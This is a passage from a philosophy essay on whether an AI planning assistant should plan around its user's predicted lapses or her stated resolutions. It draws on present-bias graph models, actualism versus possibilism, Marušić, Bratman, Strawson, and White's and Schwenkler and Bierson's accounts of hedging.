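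### Planning as a path through a graph

Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren built a general model of present-biased planning in 2014 that covers tasks with many steps, and *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2018) explains it for a wider audience. The model represents a task as a graph of points joined by arrows. Each point is a state of progress, such as "two chapters translated", and each arrow is a step that takes some effort. At every point, the person compares all the routes to the goal, counting the next step's effort in full and multiplying the effort of all later steps by β. They pick the route that seems to take the least effort, take one step, and then compare the routes from there, which may lead them to change routes.

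The goal can carry a reward, which the person also discounts by β. If even the easiest route feels like more effort than the reward is worth, they give up.

One of their examples is a student on a three-week course with two small projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16, and her β is 0.5, so future effort and rewards feel half as large to her. She does no project in week one. In week two, doing one project now and one later feels like 4 + 2, or 6, while leaving both for week three feels like 1 + 4.5, or 5.5, so she waits. In week three, the two projects take 9 units of effort and the reward feels like only 8, so she drops out.

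If the instructor requires one project by the end of week two, the student can no longer leave both for later. Doing one now and one later feels like 6, which is less than 8, so she does the first project, then the second, and passes. Removing an option helps her only because her preferences are inconsistent over time.

Dana's form is a version of a story by the economist George Akerlof, who put off posting a parcel day after day. In the graph, each day has one arrow to "done" and another to the next day, so it looks like a fan. With a β of 0.5, Dana will keep putting the form off even if the effort it takes nearly doubles each day. A form that takes 10 units of effort on day one could therefore take almost 80 on day four, and the waste grows exponentially with the number of days. Kleinberg and Oren prove that any graph where present bias wastes effort on this scale must contain a large fan.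 An assistant can therefore look for a task that Dana can put off repeatedly with little immediate consequence, and break it up with intermediate deadlines.

An assistant usually can't remove options as easily as an instructor can. Writing "first half due Tuesday" in Dana's calendar doesn't stop her from starting on Thursday. The deadline works like the one in the model only if missing it has consequences, for instance because the client expects to see a draft.

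In the model, a person sometimes reaches the goal only because the graph also contains a route that they plan to take but never will. They would never start if they could see only the route they will end up on, and they would give up halfway if the planned route were the only one. Kleinberg and Oren give the example of someone who takes up the violin believing that they will work hard enough to become a concert soloist, and ends up a happy amateur. They acknowledge that a designer could use the same structure to deceive people, which should worry users.

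### How much a helper can arrange

*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, January 2026) extended the model to include a helper who understands the person's bias and can change the graph. The person must complete certain critical steps on the way to the goal. The helper can delete arrows, which is like blocking a distraction, or add arrows from a given set, which is like offering a shortcut. The problem is to find the fewest changes that will get the person through every critical step without giving up.

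In one example, Bob is an engineer building a document-analysis tool, and his team lead, Alice, wants him to do a full evaluation before he deploys it. Bob's present-bias parameter, β, is 0.5, so the later reward of 36 feels like 18 to him. The effort of the thorough route feels like 20, which is more than the reward feels worth. Left alone, he takes a shortcut that skips the evaluation, because its effort feels like only 16. If Alice blocks the shortcut, he switches to a simplified route that feels like 18 and also skips the evaluation.

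So Alice also adds a link that takes only 1 unit, from the first stage of the simplified route to the thorough one. Bob sets out on the simplified route as before. After the first stage, finishing the simplified route feels like 12 units and crossing over to the thorough route feels like 11, so he crosses over, does the evaluation and finishes.

This works, but Bob spends 31 units of effort, when the route he thought he was starting on would have taken 26. If Alice had asked him at the start to do the thorough route, which takes 30, he would have refused. He still comes out ahead, since the reward is 36, but Alice got her evaluation by relying on his failure to foresee that he would change his mind. She is his manager and wants the evaluation for her own reasons. If a personal assistant used the same method, Dana would have to choose the critical steps, and even then she might object to the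 method.

Belova and colleagues prove that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard even for graphs only slightly more complicated than a tree, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. Some of the same researchers had earlier shown that the problem is NP-hard when the helper can only delete arrows, even if no route has more than eight steps.

However, Belova and colleagues also give an algorithm that is fast when the graph is close to a tree and the possible routes have few different total costs. Its running time is roughly

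L^O(w) × m^O(1),

where L is the number of different totals that routes to the goal can have, w is the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, and m is the number of arrows. Dana's plans probably meet both conditions. If the assistant rates each step from 0 to 5 for effort and no plan has more than 20 steps, there are at most 101 possible totals. Everyday plans also tend to have a simple structure, in which one task follows another with a few choices along the way.

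For a personal assistant, getting the inputs is probably the harder problem. The algorithm needs the user's β and the effort each step takes, including steps they have never taken. In Bob's example, the edits stop working if his β is 0.6 instead of 0.5. He starts the same way, but after the first stage, the perceived effort is 12.8 for finishing the simplified route and 13 for crossing over, so he skips the evaluation. Dana's log gives the assistant a follow-through rate, but many combinations of bias and effort could produce the same 60%. The model also assumes that the person is naive. If Dana's assistant has taught her to predict her own behaviour, she may anticipate the crossover.

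That is a reason to prefer simple uses of the forecast. Telling Dana on day one that she will probably file the form on day four requires only a rough idea of her habits, and it still works if her β is slightly higher than the assistant thinks.

### Whether unreliable people get off too easily

The main objection to planning on the forecast is that it lets people escape their duties by being unreliable. Suppose Dana's sister asks her to translate some medical records, unpaid, before a hospital appointment on Friday. The work would take all five evenings. Dana could do it, but her predicted chance of finishing is 8%, so the assistant drafts a polite refusal, and her sister has to pay a stranger. Dana gets a free week because of her own bad habits, since she would have had to help if she were more reliable.

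Timmerman and Swenson (2019) describe a starker case in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*. Gabi has $500 and wants a tablet. If she keeps the money until tomorrow, she will be able to save three lives with it, but she knows that she would buy the tablet instead. So she buys it today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. According to actualism, this is permissible, but most people would say that she is at least as blameworthy as if she had waited.

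Many actualists respond by adopting securitism, a view the philosopher Douglas Portmore developed in a 2011 book. On this view, you ought to follow the best course of action you can secure now. You can secure a course if something you can do or decide now would lead you to carry out the rest of it. If firmly deciding today to write the review would lead Professor Procrastinate to write it, he can secure it and has to accept. He should decline only if no decision he could make today would lead him to write it.

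This rules out many easy excuses. Dana can't turn her sister down just because she usually skips two evenings out of five. If she would do the work after giving her sister the television remote, or after agreeing to translate at her sister's kitchen table, then she can secure it and ought to say yes. An assistant makes this even more demanding, because it can offer arrangements she couldn't easily make alone, such as blocking sites or putting money at stake. It should look for an arrangement that would get the work done before it drafts a refusal. It should use the forecast for the best available arrangement, which could be much higher than 8%.

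Securitism still excuses people whose lapses nothing can prevent. Cohen and Timmerman point out that it could require someone to murder five people if they would otherwise murder six, even though they could refrain from murdering anyone. They also object that its advice can change. Suppose that nothing Dana decides on Sunday would get her to work on Thursday evening. Then the best plan she can secure on Sunday includes taking Thursday off. But when Thursday comes, she can simply sit down and work, so securitism will inevitably require her to abandon the plan it prescribed on Sunday.

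This is awkward for a theory of duty, but an assistant can manage it as long as it doesn't treat a predicted lapse as an instruction. It can use Sunday's forecast to choose a date for the client and still remind Dana to work on Thursday.

Actualists also separate what someone ought to do from whether they are to blame. They can say that Dana should turn her sister down, because refusing now is better than breaking a promise on Friday, and that her sister can still reasonably be annoyed with her. We don't normally blame people who do what they ought to do for good reasons, so this needs some defence, and Timmerman and Swenson offer two.

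One option is to accept Jackson and Pargetter's view that people also have a duty to take the best course open to them over their whole lives. Gabi does the better of two things today, but she still breaks this duty, because she could have kept the money and saved three lives.

The other is to trace the blame back to earlier choices. If Gabi became selfish through years of selfish decisions, she is to blame for being someone who would buy the tablet, and so for the consequences. Dana may likewise have become unreliable by repeatedly letting people down when she could have done better. If she could never have become more reliable, tracing gives no reason to blame her. Timmerman and Swenson admit that it still feels slightly wrong to excuse a Gabi who couldn't have become a better person, but they think this is much easier to accept than excusing one who could have.

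They also argue that possibilism lets people off too easily. Larry believes that he will donate $500 to save three lives tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that people should give much more to charity. He could play an online game instead, which would spare him reading philosophy, which he finds tedious, and give his opponents a little enjoyment. Since he could donate without reading anything, the best he can do is play tonight and donate tomorrow. So, according to possibilism, he may skip the reading, although he expects three people to die as a result.

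This matters for an assistant because many of its useful actions are precautions like Larry's reading. Blocking a streaming site is a little inconvenient, and Dana could simply not watch, so a strict possibilist would have trouble explaining why she ought to block it. An actualist can explain it easily, because Dana will work if she blocks the site and won't if she doesn't.

None of this fully answers the objection that Dana's sister still doesn't get her translation. Baker thinks that neither actualists nor possibilists can avoid absurd results, because ordinary moral thinking contains inconsistent ideas about what is under a person's control. But the objection applies to only some of what an assistant does. When Dana sets a restaurant budget or picks a day for the tax form, she isn't getting out of anything she owes someone else, and Fullhart notes that such cases are clearer for that reason.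 The case for planning on the forecast is weakest when the cautious plan is also convenient for Dana and leaves someone else worse off.

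## The case for planning on what the user has resolved to do

Suppose the assistant suggests offering the client Thursday, and Dana replies that she has decided to work all five evenings, so it should offer Friday. The assistant answers that someone with her record would manage this 8% of the time. She could reasonably feel that it missed the point by treating her decision as a prediction. Several philosophers would take her side without relying on the possibilists' theory of duty. Their argument concerns what a decision is and how people should respond to each other's decisions.

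### Deciding against the odds

*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) begins with someone who decides to quit smoking. They throw away their cigarettes, tell their family that they won't smoke any more, and move a dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. They have also read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers needed several attempts, often as many as eight to ten, to quit for good. Nothing sets them apart from the people in those statistics. Marušić asks whether they should believe that they will quit.

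If smokers who decide to quit believe they will succeed, they believe something that their evidence makes doubtful. If they don't believe it, it is hard to see how the decision can be serious. Someone who says "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail" doesn't seem to have made up their mind, and someone who expects to be smoking on Saturday has little reason to change that day's reservation from smoking to non-smoking.

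This problem can arise even when failure is less likely than success. If a train has a 66% chance of being on time, the evidence doesn't justify simply believing that it will be. Dana works on only 60% of the evenings she plans to, so by that standard she has the problem whenever she decides to work on even a single evening.

Marušić thinks that deciding only to try wouldn't help her. If trying means sitting down at her desk on nights when she would rather watch television, she is no more likely to try than to succeed. If it lets her stop whenever she doesn't feel like working, she hasn't decided much. This is a problem for an assistant that keeps $300 as Dana's target while expecting her to spend $420, because Dana may take a target that nobody expects her to meet as permission to stop trying whenever she doesn't feel like it.

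She could also resolve to do only what she has good evidence she will do, but that would rule out many of the decisions and promises that matter most to people. People who know the divorce rate, for example, couldn't sincerely promise to stay married.

Marušić's own answer is that there are two ways to settle whether something will happen. You can predict it from evidence or, if it is up to you, decide it by weighing the reasons for doing it. Suppose you wonder whether you will go to the park this afternoon. You would ask yourself whether you want to go and whether you have promised to be somewhere else. It would be absurd to reason instead that you will very probably go because today is Wednesday and you go every Wednesday, though a detective following you would rely on that pattern. When you have good reason to decide on something difficult, you may also believe that you will do it, even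 though a well-informed outsider should doubt it.

Something is up to you, in this sense, if you could fail to do it only by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking is up to you, but getting into Yale Law School isn't, because you could do your best and still lose out to better applicants. The distinction roughly matches the one between lapses and misjudgements. Dana should predict from her records how long a text will take, as anyone else would, but whether she sits down to work on Wednesday is for her to decide.

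### What the evidence is for

Dana's log still matters. Marušić thinks evidence of difficulty bears on what to do and how to do it, but doesn't settle the matter alone. An assistant built on his view would use the 60% to judge how much preparation five evenings will need. If the log shows she mostly skips sessions after eating out, the assistant could suggest eating at home that week. It could also open the file for her at seven, or suggest going to the library.

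An actualist would do all of this too, but disagrees with Marušić about the risk that remains afterwards. Suppose the preparation raises Dana's follow-through rate to 80%, which gives her about a 33% chance of working all five evenings. An actualist would plan for the roughly 67% chance that she misses at least one. On Marušić's view, if Dana has good reason to commit to Friday, she should plan as someone who will deliver on Friday.

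In the Gospels, Christ tells Saint Peter that Peter will deny knowing him three times, and Peter insists that he won't. Marušić thinks Peter is right not to believe the prediction, even though Peter takes it to come from God, because the choice is up to Peter and matters immensely. Marušić admits that this is uncomfortable and that some readers will see it as a refutation of his theory. The theory also requires people to give up some self-knowledge. Peter did go on to deny Christ, and someone keeping to a restaurant budget has a much weaker reason than Peter had for refusing to look at the evidence.

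Marušić's view also depends on the premise that you can't seriously decide to do something without believing that you will do it. Others, including the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, think that people can intend to do something without believing that they will. If they are right, Dana can seriously decide on five evenings and still accept the 8%. Marušić replies that it is irrational to decide to do one thing while concluding that you will do another.

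### What a plan does for the person who makes it

There is a more practical reason to keep Dana's intention separate from the forecast. According to Bratman's *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), a plan settles a question, raises further questions about how to carry out the plan, and rules out options that don't fit. People need plans because they can't think everything through again at every moment.

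Once Dana decides on Sunday to translate on Wednesday evening, she no longer has to wonder what to do that evening. She has to find time to read the source text first, and she turns down a dinner invitation because it clashes. On Tuesday she stops at the end of a chapter, expecting to start the next one on Wednesday.

An assistant that treats Dana's intention as just more data can undo all this. It gives her a 60% chance of translating on Wednesday, much as it might give a 60% chance of rain. When a friend asks for a dinner date, it treats Wednesday as 40% free. Offering that day might maximise expected value, for the same reason that clinics double-book patients who often miss appointments. But if the friend accepts, Dana can't keep the session she had planned.

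People also have to stick to their plans through some second thoughts. Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. The reasons on each side are too different to rank. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each choice makes sense by itself, but by switching between them he governs his life over time less than he would by sticking with the first. Bratman compares a person carrying out a plan to a group acting together, where the members are the same person at different times. When Dana makes a plan on Sunday, she relies on what she will do on Wednesday, and she then builds on that plan when Wednesday comes.

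If an assistant books eleven evenings for five sessions, Dana has to decide each time whether that evening is one of the five. Experiments would be needed to show whether this makes people work less.

Bratman allows for changes of plan. A law student can switch from criminal law to tort law while keeping the larger plan of getting a degree, and Dana can likewise move Wednesday's session to Saturday and keep her plan for the job. Bratman also distinguishes governing yourself from managing yourself. Ulysses ties himself to the mast so that he can't steer towards the sirens, which works, but he isn't governing himself while they sing. Blocking a streaming site on work evenings also takes away some of Dana's self-government, though less of it, and the actualists' calculation omits this loss. The loss is probably small, since Dana may care much more about delivering the translation than about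 having freely resisted a television series.

A plan can only serve these purposes if the person usually follows it. On Bratman's account, intending to do something on Wednesday depends partly on expecting to still have that intention on Wednesday. If Dana skips two evenings in five, other plans that depend on her sessions will often fail. Her intention gives the assistant good reason to keep Wednesday free for her, but little reason to let anyone else depend on the session.

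### Predicting someone who has given their word

Nothing so far rules out a forecast by the assistant. Marušić's argument is about what Dana should believe about herself, and he thinks an outsider who knows the facts, such as the smoker's doctor, should expect failure. Objecting to the forecast itself requires an account of what people owe one another when they think about each other's choices.

Many philosophers draw on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which describes two attitudes we can take towards someone. In the participant attitude, we treat them as answerable for what they do, so we can resent them, thank them and argue with them. In the objective attitude, we see them as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson thinks that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we can at most pretend to reason with them.

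In *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, Marušić and White (2018) extend this from how we treat people to what we believe about them. They imagine a partner who has betrayed your trust and now tells you that it won't happen again. You could believe them or distrust them. You could also conclude from their character and situation that there is a 60% chance they will do as they say. In that case you neither believe nor distrust them, because you have relied on the evidence instead of their word. Dana's assistant also gives her a 60% chance, and if it consults only the log, it too is relying on the evidence instead of her word.

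It is puzzling how a belief could wrong anyone. If the evidence supports the belief, a moral complaint seems to have no bearing on whether it is true. If the evidence doesn't, we can criticise the belief for that and don't seem to need a moral complaint. Marušić and White answer that we are entitled to a certain kind of regard from other people, and their beliefs can fall short of it just as their actions can.

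Marušić and White illustrate this with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker discussed earlier. Marge finds her missing fiancé's ring in Ripley's room and shows it to the fiancé's father, who tells her that there is female intuition, and then there are facts. He misjudges the evidence, but Marušić and White think his main wrong is treating her suspicion as a symptom to explain away, when she was offering him reasons that called for an answer.

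Suppose Dana says that this week will be different because her sister has taken the television remote. If the assistant treats this as just the kind of thing people with her record tend to say, it makes the father's mistake. It should instead assess her reason by considering whether losing the remote will make a difference.

Marušić and White don't claim that every prediction wrongs someone. A scientist may defend a failing research programme because they have built their career on it, and it can be right to discount the defence for that reason.

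### Believing in a friend who may fail

A narrower duty may be easier to defend. In *Believing in Others*, Paul and Morton distinguish doubting that a friend will succeed from doubting that the friend is really committed. They think only the second is likely to wrong the friend.

Paul and Morton argue that the wrong comes from what they call the diagnostic stance. For example, Jorge says he is upset because his partner was inconsiderate, and his partner tells him he is only hungry. They argue that in a close relationship we should need specific evidence of something like self-deception before we treat a person's stated commitments this way. A record of failure generally isn't enough. If a friend has started and dropped the same diet many times, we should still usually take the next attempt as genuine, because it is very hard to see yourself as capable of change when the people closest to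 you are sure you aren't.

Paul and Morton think that whether someone will succeed is a separate question, which we have to answer from evidence about ability, opportunity and willpower. Willpower is included because people can be weak-willed only about goals they really have. So a good friend could believe both that Dana sincerely means to work five evenings and that she will probably work three. That friend could also help her by keeping other opportunities open and making a failure less painful. Paul and Morton suggest that people might do best with some friends who share their optimism and others who watch for trouble.

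They do allow for optimism. Someone who takes on a hard goal may demand stronger evidence than an outsider would before concluding that they will fail, since people who give up at every setback achieve very little. Friends may adopt the same standard but don't have to. Optimism is most reasonable when the goal is distant and has no fixed deadline, because the person may still improve. It stops being reasonable when the evidence of failure is clear, as it is for a runner who can barely manage a ten-minute mile and hopes to finish a marathon in under three hours. Dana has plenty of room for reasonable optimism about becoming a reliable translator over the next year, but much less about working on five particular evenings this week.

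Some philosophers think friends owe each other more. Keller (2018), in *Belief for Someone Else's Sake*, argues that in some perfectly good friendships, people are willing to shape their beliefs for the other's benefit, even if this makes those beliefs less accurate. Rioux, in *Interpersonal Hope and Loving Attention*, thinks friendship gives us special reasons to hope that our friends will succeed.

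Soter (2025), in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, proposes a compromise that suits an assistant well. Suppose a friend is entering rehab for the fourth time and nothing much has changed. Soter argues that friendship can give you reason to accept that they will recover, without requiring you to believe it against the evidence. Accepting it means controlling how far your actual belief guides your thinking and behaviour, a little as people control an emotion. An assistant could similarly prepare as if Dana will work all five evenings, without changing its forecast.

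Acceptance has limits, though. Marušić describes a host who expects that a friend, Caitlin, won't make it to dinner but sets a place for her anyway. The host couldn't sincerely promise a son who adores Caitlin that she will be there. Likewise, an assistant that has accepted Friday for planning purposes shouldn't tell Dana that it is sure she will finish.

### A user's picture of who she is

Dana thinks of herself as someone who keeps her word. If the assistant plans for a woman who works three evenings out of five and overspends on restaurants, Dana could complain that it is planning for somebody else. Her objection would be that even an accurate forecast can be disrespectful to a person's view of herself.

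People's view of themselves is partly a standard they set and only partly a prediction of what they will do. Dana's $300 budget expresses how she wants to live. If the assistant raises it to $420, it replaces her standard with a description of her past spending. The assistant could meet much of this objection by keeping $300 as the target, whatever it forecasts she will spend.

The rest is harder to accept, because people don't generally have a right to have others share their flattering view of themselves. In *When Beliefs Wrong*, Schroeder (2018) argues that a belief wrongs someone only if it diminishes them and is false. On this view, Dana has no complaint against an accurate belief that she often skips sessions. She might have one if the assistant still believed this after she had started working at the library and keeping nearly all her sessions.

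In one of Schroeder's cases, a human resources manager suspects a young married woman of wanting a job for its maternity benefits. The manager may have decent statistics about women her age, but they are not about her in particular. An assistant that fills in a new user's missing history with other people's data runs a similar risk.

Schroeder also thinks that a belief needs more evidence when being wrong would do more harm. Someone with a peanut allergy should want better evidence than other people before they conclude that a sandwich contains almond butter. If it is bad to think too little of someone, we should want better evidence before we think poorly of them. An assistant could reasonably follow this rule for Dana's own projects. It would be a bad rule for setting delivery dates, because the client would suffer if the assistant expected too much of Dana.

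Some users, however, think of themselves as disorganised and got an assistant for that reason, so they may not want it to plan as if they will do everything they resolve to do. In *An Interpersonal Form of Faith*, Tian (2025) treats faith in someone as a way of standing in solidarity with them, but notes that it can be unwelcome and that people can reject it.

### Kornblith's reply

Kornblith, in *Against Strawsonian Epistemology*, thinks that this approach misunderstands what it is to rely on evidence. When his wife tells him that she will be late for dinner, he simply believes her. Reviewing her record of honesty first would be strange and alienating. But his trust rests on decades of evidence that she tells the truth, and he would believe her less readily if she had often lied. He can therefore base his belief on evidence without treating her as an object.

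Friends can also remain close when one doesn't fully believe everything the other says. Kornblith imagines a friend, Jerry, who is generally trustworthy but can't see his children's faults. You can be skeptical of Jerry's reports of their latest triumphs and still be close to him. Very few good relationships would exist if minor blind spots ruled them out.

In Kornblith's reply to Marušić, Ibrahim asks Mary to promise that she will quit smoking. She wants to quit but has failed many times, so he asks why he should think this time will be different. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whom Marušić quotes with approval, thinks the first answer to a question like this must be "You heard me!" Kornblith thinks this answer would give Ibrahim good reason to worry. Mary would do better to say that promising him gives her an extra reason to quit, and that she has kept other hard promises this way. To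 say this, she has to look at herself as an outsider would, and what she finds may show that she is quite capable of quitting.

This seems right about Ibrahim, and it suggests that when Dana insists on Friday, the assistant should ask her what will be different. Kornblith, Marušić and White would all want it to ask, though Kornblith would want it to treat her answer as evidence, and Marušić and White would want it to engage with the answer as a reason. They would disagree about what to do if Dana has nothing to add. On Kornblith's view, the assistant should then stay with the 8%. Marušić allows that someone who trusts a person may believe as that person does, so Dana's word could still be enough for a friend, though it is much less clear that it could be enough for software.

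### Whether software can take the participant stance

Strawson's participant stance consists largely of feelings such as resentment and gratitude. A planning assistant probably does not have these feelings, and Dana may not want an assistant that resents her for skipping Wednesday.

Part of the stance is conduct, however, and software can do some of it. Marušić and White describe people who reason together as answerable to each other, meaning that each must either accept what the other says or respond to it. An assistant can explain how it arrived at the 60%, let Dana dispute it, and change the plan if her objection is good. When she skips a session, it can ask whether she still means to finish the job instead of quietly rearranging her week. This gives Dana a chance to answer, whether the assistant is taking the stance or only imitating it.

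How the assistant should treat Dana's resolutions also depends on whether it is recording her plans or advising her. Marušić and White borrow an example from the philosopher Rae Langton, who bakes a cake with a friend and with flour, but shares the activity only with the friend. A paper diary is more like the flour. Dana uses it to record her own decisions, and it would be odd if "translate, 7 to 9 pm" appeared in 60% grey to show that she might not do it. An AI assistant replaces the diary but also gives advice, as a friend or a bookkeeper might. It should record what she has decided when it serves as her diary, but when it advises her it is an outsider, and even Marušić thinks that outsiders should go by the evidence.

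### Forecasts that nobody voices

Dana may have a complaint about the assistant's forecast even if the assistant never mentions it and she never feels insulted. Marušić and White point out that someone who privately believes that other races are inferior insults people of those races even if they never find out. Schroeder describes a father who doubts that his daughter has what it takes to be an engineer. Schroeder thinks the father wrongs her even if he hides his doubt very well, because relationships consist partly of what people believe about each other.

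Applying this to a number in a database is a stretch. Dana's relationship with her assistant isn't like a daughter's with her father, and it isn't clear that software has beliefs in the relevant sense. Also, if Dana delivers on Friday, "Dana won't make it" turns out to be false, but "an 8% chance of Friday" doesn't. So even on Schroeder's view, an assistant has a reason to keep the probability rather than conclude that she won't make it.

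The stronger complaint is about how the assistant uses its forecast. Dana announces that she will work five evenings. If the assistant then gives Wednesday to a friend and writes to the client offering Thursday, it does what it would have done if she had said nothing. An assistant that was just as sure she would fail could still let her decision shape the plan by keeping all five evenings clear, telling her the odds, and asking her which date to offer.

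### When the client pays for the belief

Holding Dana to her word may be good for her, and it does little harm to anyone else if the plan is a diet or a novel. But if the assistant drafts an email in which Dana confidently offers Friday, the client takes a 92% risk of a late translation without knowing it.

Marušić recognises that promising against the evidence can mislead the person promised, but he addresses that problem in other work. On his account, Dana may believe that she will deliver on Friday only if it is rational for her to promise it, and nobody who ignores their evidence can be practically rational. With an 8% chance of success and a client who might lose money, it is hard to see how that promise could be rational. He and the actualists may therefore give Dana the same advice, and it is difficult to say how her evidence can count against the promise without serving as a prediction.

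The assistant's position is simpler, because whether Dana works isn't up to the assistant. Dana herself can promise the client that she will deliver on Friday, but the assistant can't sincerely promise it for her, just as the host can't sincerely promise that Caitlin will come to dinner.

The participant stance treats the client, like Dana, as a person to reason with. A client who knew the odds might prefer a firm Thursday deadline or accept a Friday one with a day's grace. Dana can offer either without giving up her decision to work all five evenings.

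## The case for adjusting some plans and not others

Dana can act on the same forecast sensibly or badly. If a client asks for a date and she offers Thursday because she would probably miss Friday, she is being careful. If she has already promised Friday and takes a better-paid job for the same week because she would probably be late anyway, she is making an excuse. Actualists struggle to explain what is wrong with the second choice, while the first is hard to justify on Marušić's theory. Several philosophers have looked for a principle that would permit the first choice but not the second.

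### A phone call and a secret

In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White considers someone thinking of phoning their mother on Mother's Day. A kind call would be best, but these calls usually go badly, and this person will probably say something cruel, although they could stop themselves. White thinks they should probably send an email instead, which is a little cold but better than a cruel call.

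White's other case looks similar. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly let this one out eventually, so he tells it now, while it will impress the popular people he is with. This seems clearly wrong.

Both are cases of hedging. In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson try to explain why hedging is acceptable in the first case but not in the second.

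Expected results don't distinguish the two cases, because if Pierre is going to betray his friend anyway, it is better that someone benefits. Selfishness doesn't distinguish them either. White thinks it would still be wrong for Pierre to tell the secret to cheer up someone who has done something equally embarrassing. White also imagines a man on a strict diet who eats an extra-cheese pizza because he will soon give up the diet anyway. The man harms only himself, but he still seems to be making an excuse.

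White doesn't think predicting your own lapses in itself evades responsibility. The person who expects to be cruel on the phone knows they would drop today's good resolution once the call started, so they can't settle now how they would behave. They can accept this and still hold themselves fully responsible for what they would say.

He does accept a narrower limit, which he takes from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. A prediction about the choice you are making gives you no reason to choose either way. If Dana is deciding at seven on Wednesday whether to sit down and work, hearing that she is 60% likely to do it doesn't help her. The same figure is useful on Sunday, when she is choosing a date for the client.

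### White's rule against opportunism

White's rule is that you may not use an expected failing to gain something you would otherwise have to give up. To apply it, compare three courses of action:

- A, the best course, such as phoning and being kind;
- B, the second-best, such as sending an email;
- C, starting on the best course and failing, such as phoning and being cruel.

Reasons for preferring B to C don't count if they are also reasons for preferring B to A. Choosing B is permissible only if the remaining reasons are strong enough to justify it, given the risk of C.

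An email spares the mother's feelings compared with a cruel call but not compared with a kind one, so that reason still counts. If the caller also didn't want to spend an hour on the phone, White would exclude that reason, because an email saves the hour compared with a kind call too. White would also exclude Pierre's reason. Revealing the secret now to impress people is better for Pierre than letting it out later for nothing, but he would have to give up impressing them to keep the secret.

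In a different version of the case, White allows Pierre to tell the secret. Pierre expects that if he doesn't tell it now, he will let it out later, when it would do much more damage to his friend's reputation. Protecting the friend's reputation is not a reason to prefer telling the secret to keeping it, so that reason passes the test.

The rule partly answers the complaint that unreliable people get off too easily. Dana's sister, for example, needs medical records translated by Friday. Suppose she would be 10 units worse off going to the appointment without them and 8 worse off paying a stranger to translate them. Dana values her free evenings at 5 and loses them if she agrees to do the translation, whether or not she finishes. Together, the sisters are then 5 units worse off if Dana agrees and finishes, 8 if she refuses, and 15 if she agrees and fails.

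If every consideration counts, Dana should refuse unless her chance of finishing is above 70%. White's rule excludes her free evenings, because they would be a reason to refuse even if she were going to finish. Without them, she should accept at any chance above 20%. At 8%, she should refuse on either calculation. But if preparation raises her chance to 33%, she should accept under White's rule, though she should still refuse if every consideration counts.

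### Ordinary reasons and rules

Schwenkler and Bierson agree about Pierre but explain his mistake differently. They start from a distinction made by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If moving an object would bring down a shelf, that bad result is a reason against moving it. If castling would break the rules of chess, the rules exclude it as an option, even if it would save your queen.

Anscombe used the Greek word "logoi" for considerations of this second kind, which include rules, rights and promises. Here, "rules" refers to all of them. A rule may allow exceptions, but it excludes some of the reasons people might give for breaking it. You can't take someone's property just because you really want it, though you might be allowed to take it to feed a starving child.

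Likely failure weakens the ordinary reasons for a plan in two ways. Suppose a friend invites you to her wedding, but you are afraid of flying and would probably back out of the trip. Accepting is unlikely to get you to the wedding, which was the point of accepting. Schwenkler and Bierson call this disconnection. Accepting also has downsides, since your friend would reserve a place and you would pay for a flight. In another of their cases, a dieter expects that if they skip a snack now, they will be famished later and buy junk food from a vending machine. Skipping the snack wouldn't save calories, and the junk food would cost money. It seems fine to decline the invitation and to eat the snack.

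Schwenkler and Bierson then change one detail in each case. In the first, you have already promised to attend the wedding when you receive an equally attractive invitation for the same dates that doesn't require a flight. In the second, the person skipping the snack is keeping a religious fast. Hedging now seems wrong in both cases. The promise rules out "I would probably have backed out anyway" as a reason for taking the other invitation, and the fast rules out "I would have eaten something worse later" as a reason for eating the snack.

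This is also their diagnosis of Pierre, who treats his duty to his friend as if it were a calorie limit.

People can make such rules for themselves. The philosopher Eric Marcus suggests a case in which an ex-smoker is about to meet an old smoking friend and will probably smoke. The friend's cigarettes are terrible, so the ex-smoker considers bringing a packet of good ones. Schwenkler and Bierson think this plan is confused if the person quit by resolving not to smoke. It makes much more sense if the person quit after calculating that each cigarette does more harm than it is worth. But Schwenkler and Bierson add that people who treat each cigarette as a calculation will find it very easy to talk themselves into the next one, so most of us do better with a rule.

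An expected lapse can still justify breaking a promise when enough is at stake. Suppose you are a gambling addict and a relapse could ruin your family. You promise to go to a friend's anniversary party, then learn that it will be in a Las Vegas casino. Schwenkler and Bierson think it would be permissible to stay home, because a promise to attend a party doesn't rule out acting on a reason that serious.

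### Treating our own faults like other people's

Schwenkler and Bierson defend what they call interpersonal parity, the principle that we should take our own faults into account just as we do other people's. If a friend asks you whom to hire, you consider which candidates tend to let people down. It would be odd to ignore that tendency in yourself when you are one of the candidates.

They argue that Marušić breaks this principle. In one example, firefighters are highly paid and someone offers you the job. You are much less brave than the person who would get it if you said no. You could be brave, so on Marušić's view you shouldn't use your record to settle whether you will be. But people may die if you aren't, and you would certainly look at the record of anyone else offered the job.

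To challenge White's rule, they add that you are also slightly less fit than the other candidate. Public safety is then a small reason to turn the job down even if you would be brave. So White's rule excludes public safety altogether, including the much larger danger from your cowardice. A defender of White could probably answer by counting the two dangers separately and excluding only the one that comes from your lower fitness.

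Another of their cases, which is harder to answer, involves Leanne, whose friend tells her a funny, harmless secret and bets her $20 that she can't keep it until the end of the night. Leanne will probably blurt it out at some point, so when a good moment comes, she tells it and gives up the $20. This seems fine, but White's rule forbids it for the same reason it forbids Pierre's betrayal: she gains something she would have given up if she had better self-control. Schwenkler and Bierson can easily explain the difference, because Pierre owes his friend silence, while Leanne has only $20 to lose.

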